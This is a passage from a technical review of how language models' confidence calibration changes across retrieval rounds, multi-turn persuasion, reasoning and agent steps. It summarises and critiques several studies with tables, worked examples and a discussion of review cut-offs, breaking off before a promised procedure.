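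Chhikara stored these answers and replayed them to a controller, a simple rule that uses the confidence to decide whether to accept the current answer or reveal the next batch. One replay used raw confidence and the other used recalibrated confidence. Both used the same answers and passages, so any difference in the results comes from the confidence scores.

The recalibration map was an isotonic regression fitted to the answers each model gave, before any retrieval, to 4,910 questions outside the test set. Each cell below gives the raw ECE on the 2,457 test questions, then the ECE after applying this map.

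| Batches seen | Mistral | GPT-OSS | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.442 → 0.025 | 0.277 → 0.025 | 0.255 → 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.274 → 0.181 | 0.122 → 0.095 | 0.220 → 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 → 0.167 | 0.127 → 0.086 | 0.210 → 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.154 → 0.230 | 0.061 → 0.080 | 0.128 → 0.146 |

Raw ECE was much lower after three rounds than before retrieval, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Mistral's accuracy on the two datasets combined rose from 32% to 76%. Assuming Mistral was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence rose only from about 76% to 91%.

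Chhikara doesn't report AUROC by round, so it is unclear whether the ranking improved too. The published counts do show that confidence after the third round still carried some information about correctness:

| Model | Answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | Their accuracy | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2,293 of 2,457 | 79% | about 37% |
| GPT-OSS | 1,713 of 2,457 | 93% | about 57% |
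| Qwen3 | 2,018 of 2,457 | 87% | about 52% |

### How an early correction becomes an overcorrection

After the third round, the map made ECE worse for all three models. Mistral's 2,293 high-confidence answers had a mean raw confidence of 0.930 and an accuracy of 0.789, so the model was overconfident by 14 percentage points. The map lowered their mean confidence to 0.557, which made the model underconfident by 23 points.

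An isotonic map records how often answers with a given score were right in the data used to fit it. Before retrieval, Mistral's answers with these scores were right about 56% of the time, so 0.557 was a good estimate. After three batches of evidence, answers with the same scores were right 79% of the time, but the map still returned 0.557 because it takes only the score as input.

Bayes' rule separates two things that can change between rounds. For a score $s$,

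$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{\Pr(s\mid\text{correct})}{\Pr(s\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The first factor on the right is the overall odds of a correct answer, and the second is how strongly the score indicates a correct answer. Retrieval raised Mistral's overall odds from about 0.47 to 3.2. If the second factor had stayed the same, Mistral's high-confidence answers would have been right about 89% of the time. They were right only 79% of the time because a high score had become weaker evidence. After retrieval, about 82% of Mistral's wrong answers also had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

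After three rounds, GPT-OSS needed no correction in this group because its mean confidence was 0.930 and its accuracy was 0.934, but the map lowered its confidence to 0.884. The map also lowered Qwen3's confidence from 0.988 to 0.730, below its accuracy of 0.871. Fitting a separate map for each round would avoid this mismatch but require more labelled answers.

The map also changed which answers the controller accepted. The controller accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieved another batch, up to three times. With raw confidence, it accepted nearly all of Mistral's HotpotQA answers before any retrieval, and 42.1% of them were right. With the map, it accepted an answer to only 55.7% of the questions, but 83.1% of those answers were right.

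On MuSiQue, the same map led the controller to accept answers to only 7.3% of the questions, and 45.5% of those answers were right. Accepting every answer after three rounds would have given 54.9% accuracy, so the controller rejected many correct answers, and those it accepted were right less often than if it had accepted them all.

Chhikara's passages always included the needed evidence by the third round. With a real search engine, which often misses that evidence, accuracy would rise less and the early map might overcorrect less.

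### Confidence in errors after a search

A model can become better calibrated overall and still grow more confident in its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence with and without tools, only on questions it got wrong in every setting. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, prompting the model to search raised its mean confidence in these errors from 0.879 to 0.901, and a version trained to search reached 0.948. On MATH-500, prompting the model to run code lowered its confidence in errors from 0.971 to 0.913.

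Xuan and colleagues conclude from confidence in wrong answers that search causes overconfidence and that running code reduces it. Confidence in wrong answers doesn't measure overall calibration, a limitation that also applies to the always-wrong questions Mei and colleagues studied. Prompted search raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 34.3%, far more than it raised confidence in wrong answers, so overall overconfidence may well have fallen. Prompted code use lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so overall overconfidence may have grown there.

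Incomplete evidence may be especially risky. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) found that giving a model one confirmed fact toward a multi-step answer made confident wrong answers more common. These errors disappeared once the model had all the evidence.

Token confidence can also be high because a model is copying words from a document, which makes them easy to predict. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) studied the search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, which made eight attempts at each question. Tokens found in the retrieved documents had log-probabilities 0.50 higher on average than other tokens, which corresponds to probabilities about 1.6 times as high. The median attempt copied 93% of its content words.

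As copying increased, the DeepConf scores of different attempts at the same question became more alike. The scores still had an AUROC of 0.837 across all attempts, probably in part because some questions were harder than others. When Kook and colleagues left out the copied tokens, the scores spread out again but did not get better at separating right attempts from wrong ones. Copying therefore explains why the scores are so similar, but only partly explains why they separate right from wrong attempts poorly.

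### Persuasion over two turns

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 TriviaQA questions, sent one follow-up message after each answer, and had the model answer again. The model got 59.5% right at first. What happened next depended mostly on whether the message named an answer:

| Follow-up message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy afterward | Change in stated confidence |
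|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% | −0.10 |
| Disagrees | 12 | 71 | 30.0% | −0.16 |
| Disagrees and names the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% | −0.15 |
| Disagrees and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% | −0.17 |

Most of the 15 apparent losses in the third row come from errors in matching answers to the reference list.

For the last row, Tran compared four measures of confidence on the 195 conversations with a usable stated confidence at both turns. Answer likelihood is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The probe learned to predict correctness from hidden states at the first turn. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

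| Measure | ECE, first turn | ECE, second turn | AUROC, first turn | AUROC, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |

Stated confidence improved on both measures after persuasion, while answer likelihood got worse on both. Researchers who recorded only one of the two would reach opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

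P(True) kept its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones because it fell by 0.85 on average when a right answer became a wrong one. Answer likelihood showed no such drop, probably because the new answer often repeats words from the user's message, which makes it easy to predict.

### A lower ECE from worse answers

The model's mean stated confidence was 0.28 at the first turn, when 59% of its answers were right, and 0.10 at the second, when 44% were right. It was underconfident both times, and the average shortfall grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34, so the fall in the ECE of stated confidence doesn't mean that the model had become better at judging its odds of being right.

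ECE could still fall because it counts both overconfidence and underconfidence. The published averages imply that overconfident groups of answers added about 0.09 to ECE at the first turn and 0.02 at the second, while underconfident groups added about 0.40 and then 0.36. The model had lowered its confidence, but persuasion had also made more of its answers wrong, which brought accuracy closer to the low confidence scores. If the model had always stated a confidence of 0, the fall in accuracy alone would have reduced ECE even more, from 0.59 to 0.44.

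When the user named the correct answer, stated confidence fell by almost as much, to about 0.13, but accuracy rose to 84.5%, so ECE must have been about 0.7 or more. The model lowered its confidence whether its accuracy rose or fell, so the two moved in the same direction only when the user misled it.

The gain in AUROC is more encouraging, because the later stated confidence was more often higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it comes from one model and fewer than 200 conversations. The general drop in stated confidence also seems particular to Qwen2.5-7B, since Phi-4's confidence rose after all four kinds of message that Tran tested on it.

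*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for stated confidence with the same model and dataset. The model's ECE rose from 0.436 to 0.582 after a persuasive message. ECE rose in eight of the nine pairings of three models with three question sets. One likely reason for the disagreement is that falling accuracy raises ECE when a model is overconfident but can lower it when the model is underconfident, as it was in Tran's test.

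The two studies agree that persuasion makes answer likelihood less well calibrated. Zhang, Li and colleagues also show that much of the harm comes from having the conversation in context, which makes wrong answers look likely. With the conversation included, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.264. When they computed the likelihood of the same kind of second-turn answers with only the original question as context, its ECE was 0.081, barely above the 0.076 for first-turn answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not report AUROC.

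### Five turns of elaboration

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether models grow more confident simply by building on their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. As a control, each model answered the same question five times in separate conversations.

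The main hypothesis, registered in advance, was that stated confidence would rise over the five turns. It failed:

| Model | Change in confidence | ECE at turns 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | 0.352, 0.115, 0.344, 0.076, 0.320 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059, 0.629 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066, 0.333 |

Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it went in the opposite direction. Each model was tested on just 15 questions, five each of factual, technical and open-ended. Nearly all of the change came from the open-ended questions, on which confidence fell by 0.094 for Claude and rose by 0.026 for GPT-5.2 and 0.004 for Gemini. Confidence on factual questions did not change for any model.

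Harshavardhan nevertheless argues that self-anchoring disrupts calibration in all three models, and describes Gemini's ECE as flat during the conversation but improving from 0.327 to 0.005 over the separate conversations. Gemini's ECE actually ranged from 0.066 to 0.333 during the conversation, and all three models had higher ECE at turns 1, 3 and 5 than at turns 2 and 4. A model also cannot improve over separate conversations, because it remembers nothing from one to the next.

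Differences in scoring are a more likely explanation. Open-ended questions have no single right answer, and Claude's answers to them got almost no credit at turns 1 and 5. If a model is nearly certain of all 15 answers and five are marked wrong, its ECE is about one third, which is close to what all three models had at the first turn. The ECE figures may therefore mostly reflect how the open-ended answers were marked.

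A much larger experiment did find that a model's earlier answer affects its later confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) put 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B and then let it change its answers. It did so 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when that answer was visible. The model was also more confident in its first answer when that answer was visible.

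Debates give clearer evidence of worsening calibration. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debating other models put their chance of winning at 72.9% on average at the start and 83.3% by the end. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%, and the excess grew from 23 to 33 percentage points. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was 50%, their average estimate rose to 57.1%. These averages don't show whether winners gained more confidence than losers, which would have made confidence better at separating the two.

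Confidence can also rise after a turn that adds no information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a city from a series of hints and sometimes replaced a hint with an empty exchange. Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) rose from 0.52 to 0.67 after an empty exchange, about half as much as after a real hint. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.74 to 0.85, slightly more than after a real hint. But in a game of twenty questions, empty exchanges lowered P(True) by about 4 percentage points on average.

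Zhang, Yang and colleagues got more sensible confidence estimates when they instead asked whether the hints were enough to single out one answer. The probability of "yes" usually fell after an empty exchange. For Llama-3.1-70B in the city game, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03, whereas it rose to 0.28 after a real hint.

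## Why a model grows surer of what it has already written

A language model's confidence in an answer can rise if it treats text it has already written as evidence, even when that text adds no information about the question. This self-conditioning is the main candidate explanation for overconfidence late in generation. It doesn't explain why later confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, which needs a second cause, such as later text that exposes mistakes.

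### Why confidence in the favoured answer rises

Let $x$ be a question, $r$ the reasoning a model samples and $a$ a possible answer. By the law of total probability,

$$\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r) = p(a\mid x)$$

Averaged over everything the model might write, its confidence in any fixed answer stays the same. But researchers usually read its confidence in whichever answer it favours after writing $r$, and that confidence can't fall on average:

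$$\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,\max_a p(a\mid x,r) \;\ge\; \max_a p(a\mid x)$$

This is because the highest probability after any $r$ is at least the probability of the answer that was the favourite at the start.

Real evidence also raises confidence. A doctor is usually more confident in the leading diagnosis after a blood test than before it. But the test result depends on the illness, so the doctor's accuracy rises too. A model's sampled reasoning, however, depends only on the question and the model's random choices. If the model's first probabilities already made full use of the question, sampling more text can't improve its accuracy.

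Suppose a model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and these are the true odds. It then samples reasoning that settles on A or B at those same rates, and gives the chosen answer a confidence of 0.99. It is right with A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and right with B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Its accuracy is therefore 52%, and its confidence is too high by 0.47. Averaged over all samples, its confidence in A is still about 0.60, as the first equation requires.

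Part of the gap arises because the model chooses B, the less likely answer, 40% of the time. If it always wrote reasoning for A, it would be right 60% of the time and the gap would be 0.39.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error self-delusion and illustrates it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so the expert's choice reveals the prize's location. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its own pick like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

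The correct inference treats the model's choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. With $\theta$ for the location of the prize,

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

When a model picks a box without knowing where the prize is, its pick is not evidence of the prize's location, although what it finds on opening the box is. Conditioning on the pick is harmless if the model, like the expert, already knows the location. The same problem may arise with text. People who write down a fact often know it, so in training data the sentence is good evidence that the fact is true, but a model can generate the same sentence without having learned the fact. This would help explain why thinking raised stated confidence without improving accuracy much on SimpleQA's hard factual questions.

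### Where the uncertainty goes

In the 60/40 example, a single run ends at 0.99 and no longer shows the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty appears only across runs, 60% of which end at A. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) bases a measure of uncertainty on this idea. The measure requires that, as the model conditions on its own answers, its probabilities form a martingale, meaning that their expected future value equals their present value. The probabilities then settle to a limit in each run, and the distribution of these limits across runs measures the model's uncertainty. This is one reason agreement among samples can stay informative when confidence within each run is saturated.

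Actual models don't always meet the requirement. *Martingale Score* (2025) used regression to test whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief changes during reasoning, which it shouldn't if the updates are coherent. The starting belief consistently predicted the change, which the paper attributes to entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of what the model already believes. The model in the 60/40 example passes this test and is still overconfident by 0.47, so entrenchment would add to the overconfidence from self-conditioning.

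### How discrimination can still rise

Self-conditioning alone can remove a model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half of the questions have true odds of 90/10 and the other half 60/40. Before reasoning, the model's confidence is 0.9 or 0.6, ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.70. If the model then samples reasoning and assigns 0.99 confidence to every answer it reaches, AUROC falls to 0.50 and ECE rises to 0.32.

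Discrimination rises only if later text affects confidence in right and wrong answers differently. In the earlier example of questions with 60/40 odds, suppose the model checks its work after settling on an answer. It finds a contradiction in half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, and each contradiction lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.90.

| Reading | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
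| Before reasoning | 0 | 0.50 |
| After settling on an answer | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| After the check | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Between the first and last readings, the confidence scores become much better at separating right answers from wrong ones and much less accurate as probabilities. The check provides useful information, but the model lowers its confidence far too little. Every answer with a contradiction is wrong and should have a confidence of 0, while the rest are right 68% of the time.

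A model's own text can contain useful information because its first probabilities don't reflect everything that follows from the question. Writing out a calculation derives some of those consequences and can expose contradictions, which may be why LLaDA's confidence fell much further for wrong sums than for wrong facts. Exploring alternatives may help for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models gave better-calibrated confidence when examples in the prompt led them to explore and backtrack.

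### The tunnel vision index

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, propose a measure of how much a model's reasoning narrows its distribution over answers. With $H$ for entropy and $Y$ for the answer, their tunnel index is

$$\mathrm{TI} = H(Y\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[H(Y\mid x,r)\bigr]$$

In the 60/40 example, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.06, so the index is about 0.62. The index measures how much certainty the model gains, whether or not the gain is justified. A calculation that leads to the right answer can raise the index as much as a baseless guess.

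They also give a theorem about averaging the answer probabilities from $m$ samples of reasoning. It says that the expected index is at least TI and approaches TI as $m$ grows. That contradicts their own definition, because with one sample the expected index is exactly TI. Averaging more samples makes the answer distribution less concentrated, so the index falls from TI toward

$$H(Y\mid x) - H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_r[p(Y\mid x,r)]\bigr)$$

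In the 60/40 example, it falls from 0.62 to about 0. With enough samples, the model would choose A every time with a confidence of about 0.60, and it would be calibrated again. Their practical conclusion that averaging reduces tunnel vision is therefore right, even though the bound is in the wrong direction.

Less random decoding doesn't necessarily increase the index, contrary to another claim by Epstein and colleagues. In the example, a model that always writes reasoning for A has the same index of 0.62, but averaging wouldn't help that model because all of its samples would agree.

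In the experiments, models were asked once for ranges around numerical estimates, and the ranges they gave as 99% certain contained the true value only about 65% of the time. The models were severely overconfident, but the experiments did not test tunnel vision or show whether reasoning caused the overconfidence.

### Hypothesis lock-in

Hiremath and Hiremath offer a more specific theory, hypothesis lock-in, to explain their proposed fall and rise in ECE. The theory is that the model draws a first guess, writes reasoning conditioned on that guess, and states a confidence that depends on how consistently the reasoning supports the guess. They argue that this consistency grows as the reasoning gets longer, so confidence rises. Accuracy stays the same because, in their theory, it depends only on the first guess.

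The proof assumes that the model never revises its first guess. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models do revise it, and accuracy in their experiment was much higher with heavy reasoning than with none.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gives broader evidence against the assumption. It examined five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found the first step where a model's interim answer matched its final one. Most models needed 40% to 60% of their reasoning to reach that step on half of the questions. On the other half, no interim answer had matched by then, so the first guess usually can't have been the final answer.

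Lock-in is more plausible late in the reasoning. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the first match. Once an answer stops changing, its correctness is fixed, so any further rise in confidence in a wrong answer adds to the error.

ECE can fall as confidence grows, even if the model's guess stays fixed. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. As that confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.60, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0. If confidence then rises to 0.99, ECE climbs to 0.39. Lock-in can therefore produce the proposed curve if the model starts out underconfident. Hiremath and Hiremath instead attribute the initial fall to reasoning that corrects errors, but errors can't be corrected in their lock-in model.

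### When the reasoning names the answer

The most direct test of self-conditioning comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how well confidence ranked answers with and without a chain of thought, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (best possible). In each cell of these results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure without reasoning comes first:

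| Task | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| General knowledge | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert-level exam | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Visual mathematics | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Reasoning made answer probability much worse at ranking answers on all four tasks, even the two where it raised accuracy. Agreement among samples ranked answers better after reasoning on three tasks but worse on the fourth, pet breeds.

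Welch and colleagues think this happens because the model often settles on an answer in its reasoning before formally giving it, which makes the answer's tokens easy to predict. To test this, they took 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the reasoning contained the predicted answer. They masked every mention of that answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability.

Masking raised the ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the score of 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so changes in accuracy can't explain the improvement.

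Answer probability was also higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the saturation. On the mathematics task, masking the answer also helped, but masking random tokens made ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed parts of the calculation that helped separate right from wrong answers.

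*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise in confidence in seven text models. Each model answered the MMLU exam questions once directly and once after reasoning. Reasoning raised expected calibration error (ECE) in five models and lowered it in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy had improved.

Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times, so its accuracy on them didn't change. ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. On the full exam, confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, though confidence in right answers had less room to rise because it started closer to 1. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear how the ranking changed.

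### The same answer after different text

A model's confidence in an answer can change even when it does no reasoning between measurements. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and measured the answer's token confidence after two different contexts. One was the bare question. The other was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

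| Token confidence | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |

Average ECE barely changed because token confidence went from too low to too high. Mean token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. In individual combinations, the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence shifted by 0.287 on average, entirely because token confidence changed.

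AUROC was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations, but ECE was lower in only eight. In the other 12, the confidence scores for the same answers separated right from wrong better but were no better calibrated. A change of prompt can therefore produce much the same pattern as late generation, without any new reasoning.

Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, but part of it may come from how the answers were chosen. The model had picked the most probable token at each position after the original prompt, so those tokens score well there. When Kim and Kang compared each answer with one the same model had produced under a different instruction, the original answer scored 0.187 higher after the original prompt but only 0.008 higher after the bare question.

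Presenting an answer as the model's own also raises confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same multiple-choice answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. Averaged over six models, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked for the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher by 0.10 to 0.26.

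The effect varied a lot, and for Llama-3.1-70B the stated percentages differed by only 1.5 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and an overconfident model could improve its ECE just by lowering every score. They did not report AUROC. Because they inserted the answers themselves, the experiment tests whether confidence depends on whose answer it appears to be, not on whether the model generated it.

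### Commitment and correctness

Stated confidence may partly measure how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. First, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know". The first stage did not mention this choice.

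The study covered four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B) and four with it (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode). Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. For token confidence in the models without reasoning, the difference was 0.015, which is not statistically significant.

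This could happen even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its confidence passes a threshold, that confidence predicts its choices well, even if it tracks the truth poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

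That result doesn't fully settle the matter. If a model commits by comparing its stated confidence with a threshold, random errors in that confidence also affect whether it commits, so the errors would predict commitment but not correctness. Kumaran says pure noise should predict neither, but that would be true only if the noise did not affect whether the model commits.

Hidden states give stronger evidence that a model's confidence in an answer differs from the answer's correctness. A probe on Gemma 4's hidden states, read immediately after it answered and before it saw the second prompt, predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Changing the hidden states along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

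If writing more text in support of an answer makes a model more committed to it, the model's stated confidence could rise without any gain in accuracy. Kumaran did not compare early and late readings, so it is still unknown whether commitment grows during generation.

### Rival explanations

Overconfidence can grow without any self-conditioning if later readings cover harder questions, because accuracy can fall more than confidence does. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models guess how long a person would live and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident on easy versions. As the task got harder, their confidence fell, but by less than their accuracy.

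Later confidence readings may also cover different outputs than earlier ones, and Mallappa and others found that long chains are more often wrong. The choice of which answer to score can also distort the measured drift. In the 60/40 example, the early confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated for answer A. But if a researcher scores it against the model's final answer, which is right 52% of the time, the early ECE becomes 0.08 and the drift looks smaller than it is.

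The text around the reasoning may differ between confidence readings. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked models for their confidence in the same partial reasoning with and without additional context. On average, they were less confident without the additional context.

Different checks would identify each cause:

| Possible cause | Check | Result if it explains the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Changing accuracy | Keep only questions with the same answer at both readings | The drift disappears |
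| Changing set of outputs | Follow the same outputs through every reading | The drift disappears |
| Mismatched labels | Score each reading by its own answer and by the final answer | The drift depends on the choice of label |
| Changing context | Use the late prompt without the reasoning | The drift appears anyway |
| Self-conditioning | Randomly choose which answer the reasoning supports | Confidence follows the reasoning, right or wrong |

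Fu and colleagues' comparison of unchanged answers rules out the first three causes, but they used different prompts for the two readings, so some of the rise in ECE could come from the kind of context effect that Kim and Kang measured. The masking test by Welch and colleagues is better controlled because it changed only the reasoning, and it supports self-conditioning as a cause of worse discrimination.

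The last check could measure both effects at once. Suppose each question has two answers, one of them right, and a coin flip decides which one the model must argue for. Accuracy is then 50% by design. If confidence is 0.99 whichever answer the model argues for, self-conditioning accounts for the whole 0.49 gap between confidence and accuracy. If confidence is 0.99 for right answers and 0.90 for wrong ones, the model is still badly overconfident, but writing the argument has helped it separate the two.

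## Using late confidence to rank, abstain or stop

A system needs only a good ranking to pick the best of several outputs or send the least confident ones to a reviewer. The confidence values themselves must be accurate when the system tells a user the odds, calculates the expected loss from an error, or applies a fixed threshold, as some rules for ending reasoning early do.

Suppose an error costs 20, a review costs 1, and a review always catches the error. If an output has a chance $e$ of being wrong, accepting it without review costs $20e$ on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper than reviewing only if

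$$20e < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad e < 0.05$$

If a wrong output costs 20 and a review costs 1, accepting an output with a confidence of 0.96 without review seems reasonable, because the expected cost of error is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. But if only 60% of outputs with that score are right, the expected cost is 20 × 0.4 = 8, eight times the cost of a review.

### Setting a cut-off from labelled outputs

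The same scores can still support a good decision if the team checks how often outputs in each range were actually wrong. Take 1,000 invented outputs that the team has already marked right or wrong:

| Confidence | Outputs | Errors | Cost of accepting all | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 160 | 400 |
| 0.98–0.99 | 200 | 8 (4%) | 160 | 200 |
| 0.97–0.98 | 200 | 24 (12%) | 480 | 200 |
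| 0.95–0.97 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 1,600 | 200 |

Every score is above 0.95, so a team that trusts the scores as probabilities accepts every output, at a cost of 2,400. Reviewing every output costs 1,000. The cheapest policy is to accept outputs that score 0.98 or higher and review the rest, which costs 720. This policy uses the scores only to sort the outputs.

The team should look at the error rate just above the cut-off, not the average over everything it accepts. With a cut-off of 0.97, exactly 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, which seems to meet the target. But the total cost is 1,000, no better than reviewing everything, because outputs between 0.97 and 0.98 are wrong 12% of the time.

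Small samples make the cut-off uncertain. Eight errors in 200 outputs are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 8%, so the second group may not belong above the cut-off. Even if a team finds no errors, it needs 59 labelled outputs from a range to be 95% sure that the error rate there is below 5%.

One cut-off can also fail when the same score means different things for different kinds of output. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options and doesn't generate text. On 1,065 synthetic questions, it was overconfident by 22 percentage points when there were 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points when there were three to five. They then tried to have Laya answer as many questions as possible with an error rate of 10%:

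| Rule | Questions answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, raw confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off, each group recalibrated | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A cut-off for each group, raw confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Separate cut-offs on the raw scores worked almost as well as recalibration. The same should hold for stages of generation. If a score of 0.96 corresponds to a different chance of being right at step 3 than at step 30, a team can set a cut-off for each step without converting the scores into probabilities.

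### Checking confidence at each stage

Overall ECE can be low even when late confidence is badly miscalibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for documents in up to six steps. At each step, the model stated the chance that its final answer would be right. Across all steps, ECE was 0.125, and a single isotonic map lowered it to 0.028.

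The last two columns show mean confidence minus accuracy at each step, in percentage points, before and after applying that map:

| Step | Runs still going | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | Gap after one map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 65.7% | 49.0% | −16.6 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 299 | 65.9% | 63.4% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 68.0% | 84.2% | +16.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 34.5% | 62.4% | +27.8 | +26.3 |
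| 5 | 29 | 27.6% | 55.9% | +28.3 | +31.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 13.3% | 45.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 |

The map corrected the early steps, which supply most of the data, and left the late overconfidence in place or made it worse.

The drift in this table has two causes. From step 1 to step 3, stated confidence rose from 49% to 84% while accuracy barely changed, so the model went from underconfident to overconfident. After step 3, most of the successful runs had finished. Accuracy among the rest was about half as high, and confidence didn't fall enough to match. At step 5, stated confidence is about twice the actual accuracy whichever cause is responsible, so a user watching a run doesn't need to separate the two, but a researcher who wants to know whether generation itself changes calibration does.

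The result was similar in a longer test, where Qwen3.5-9B carried out simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Its gap rose from −11.7 points over the first ten steps to +42.0 over the last ten.

The following procedure would reveal such a drift. Much of it comes from Lin and colleagues.

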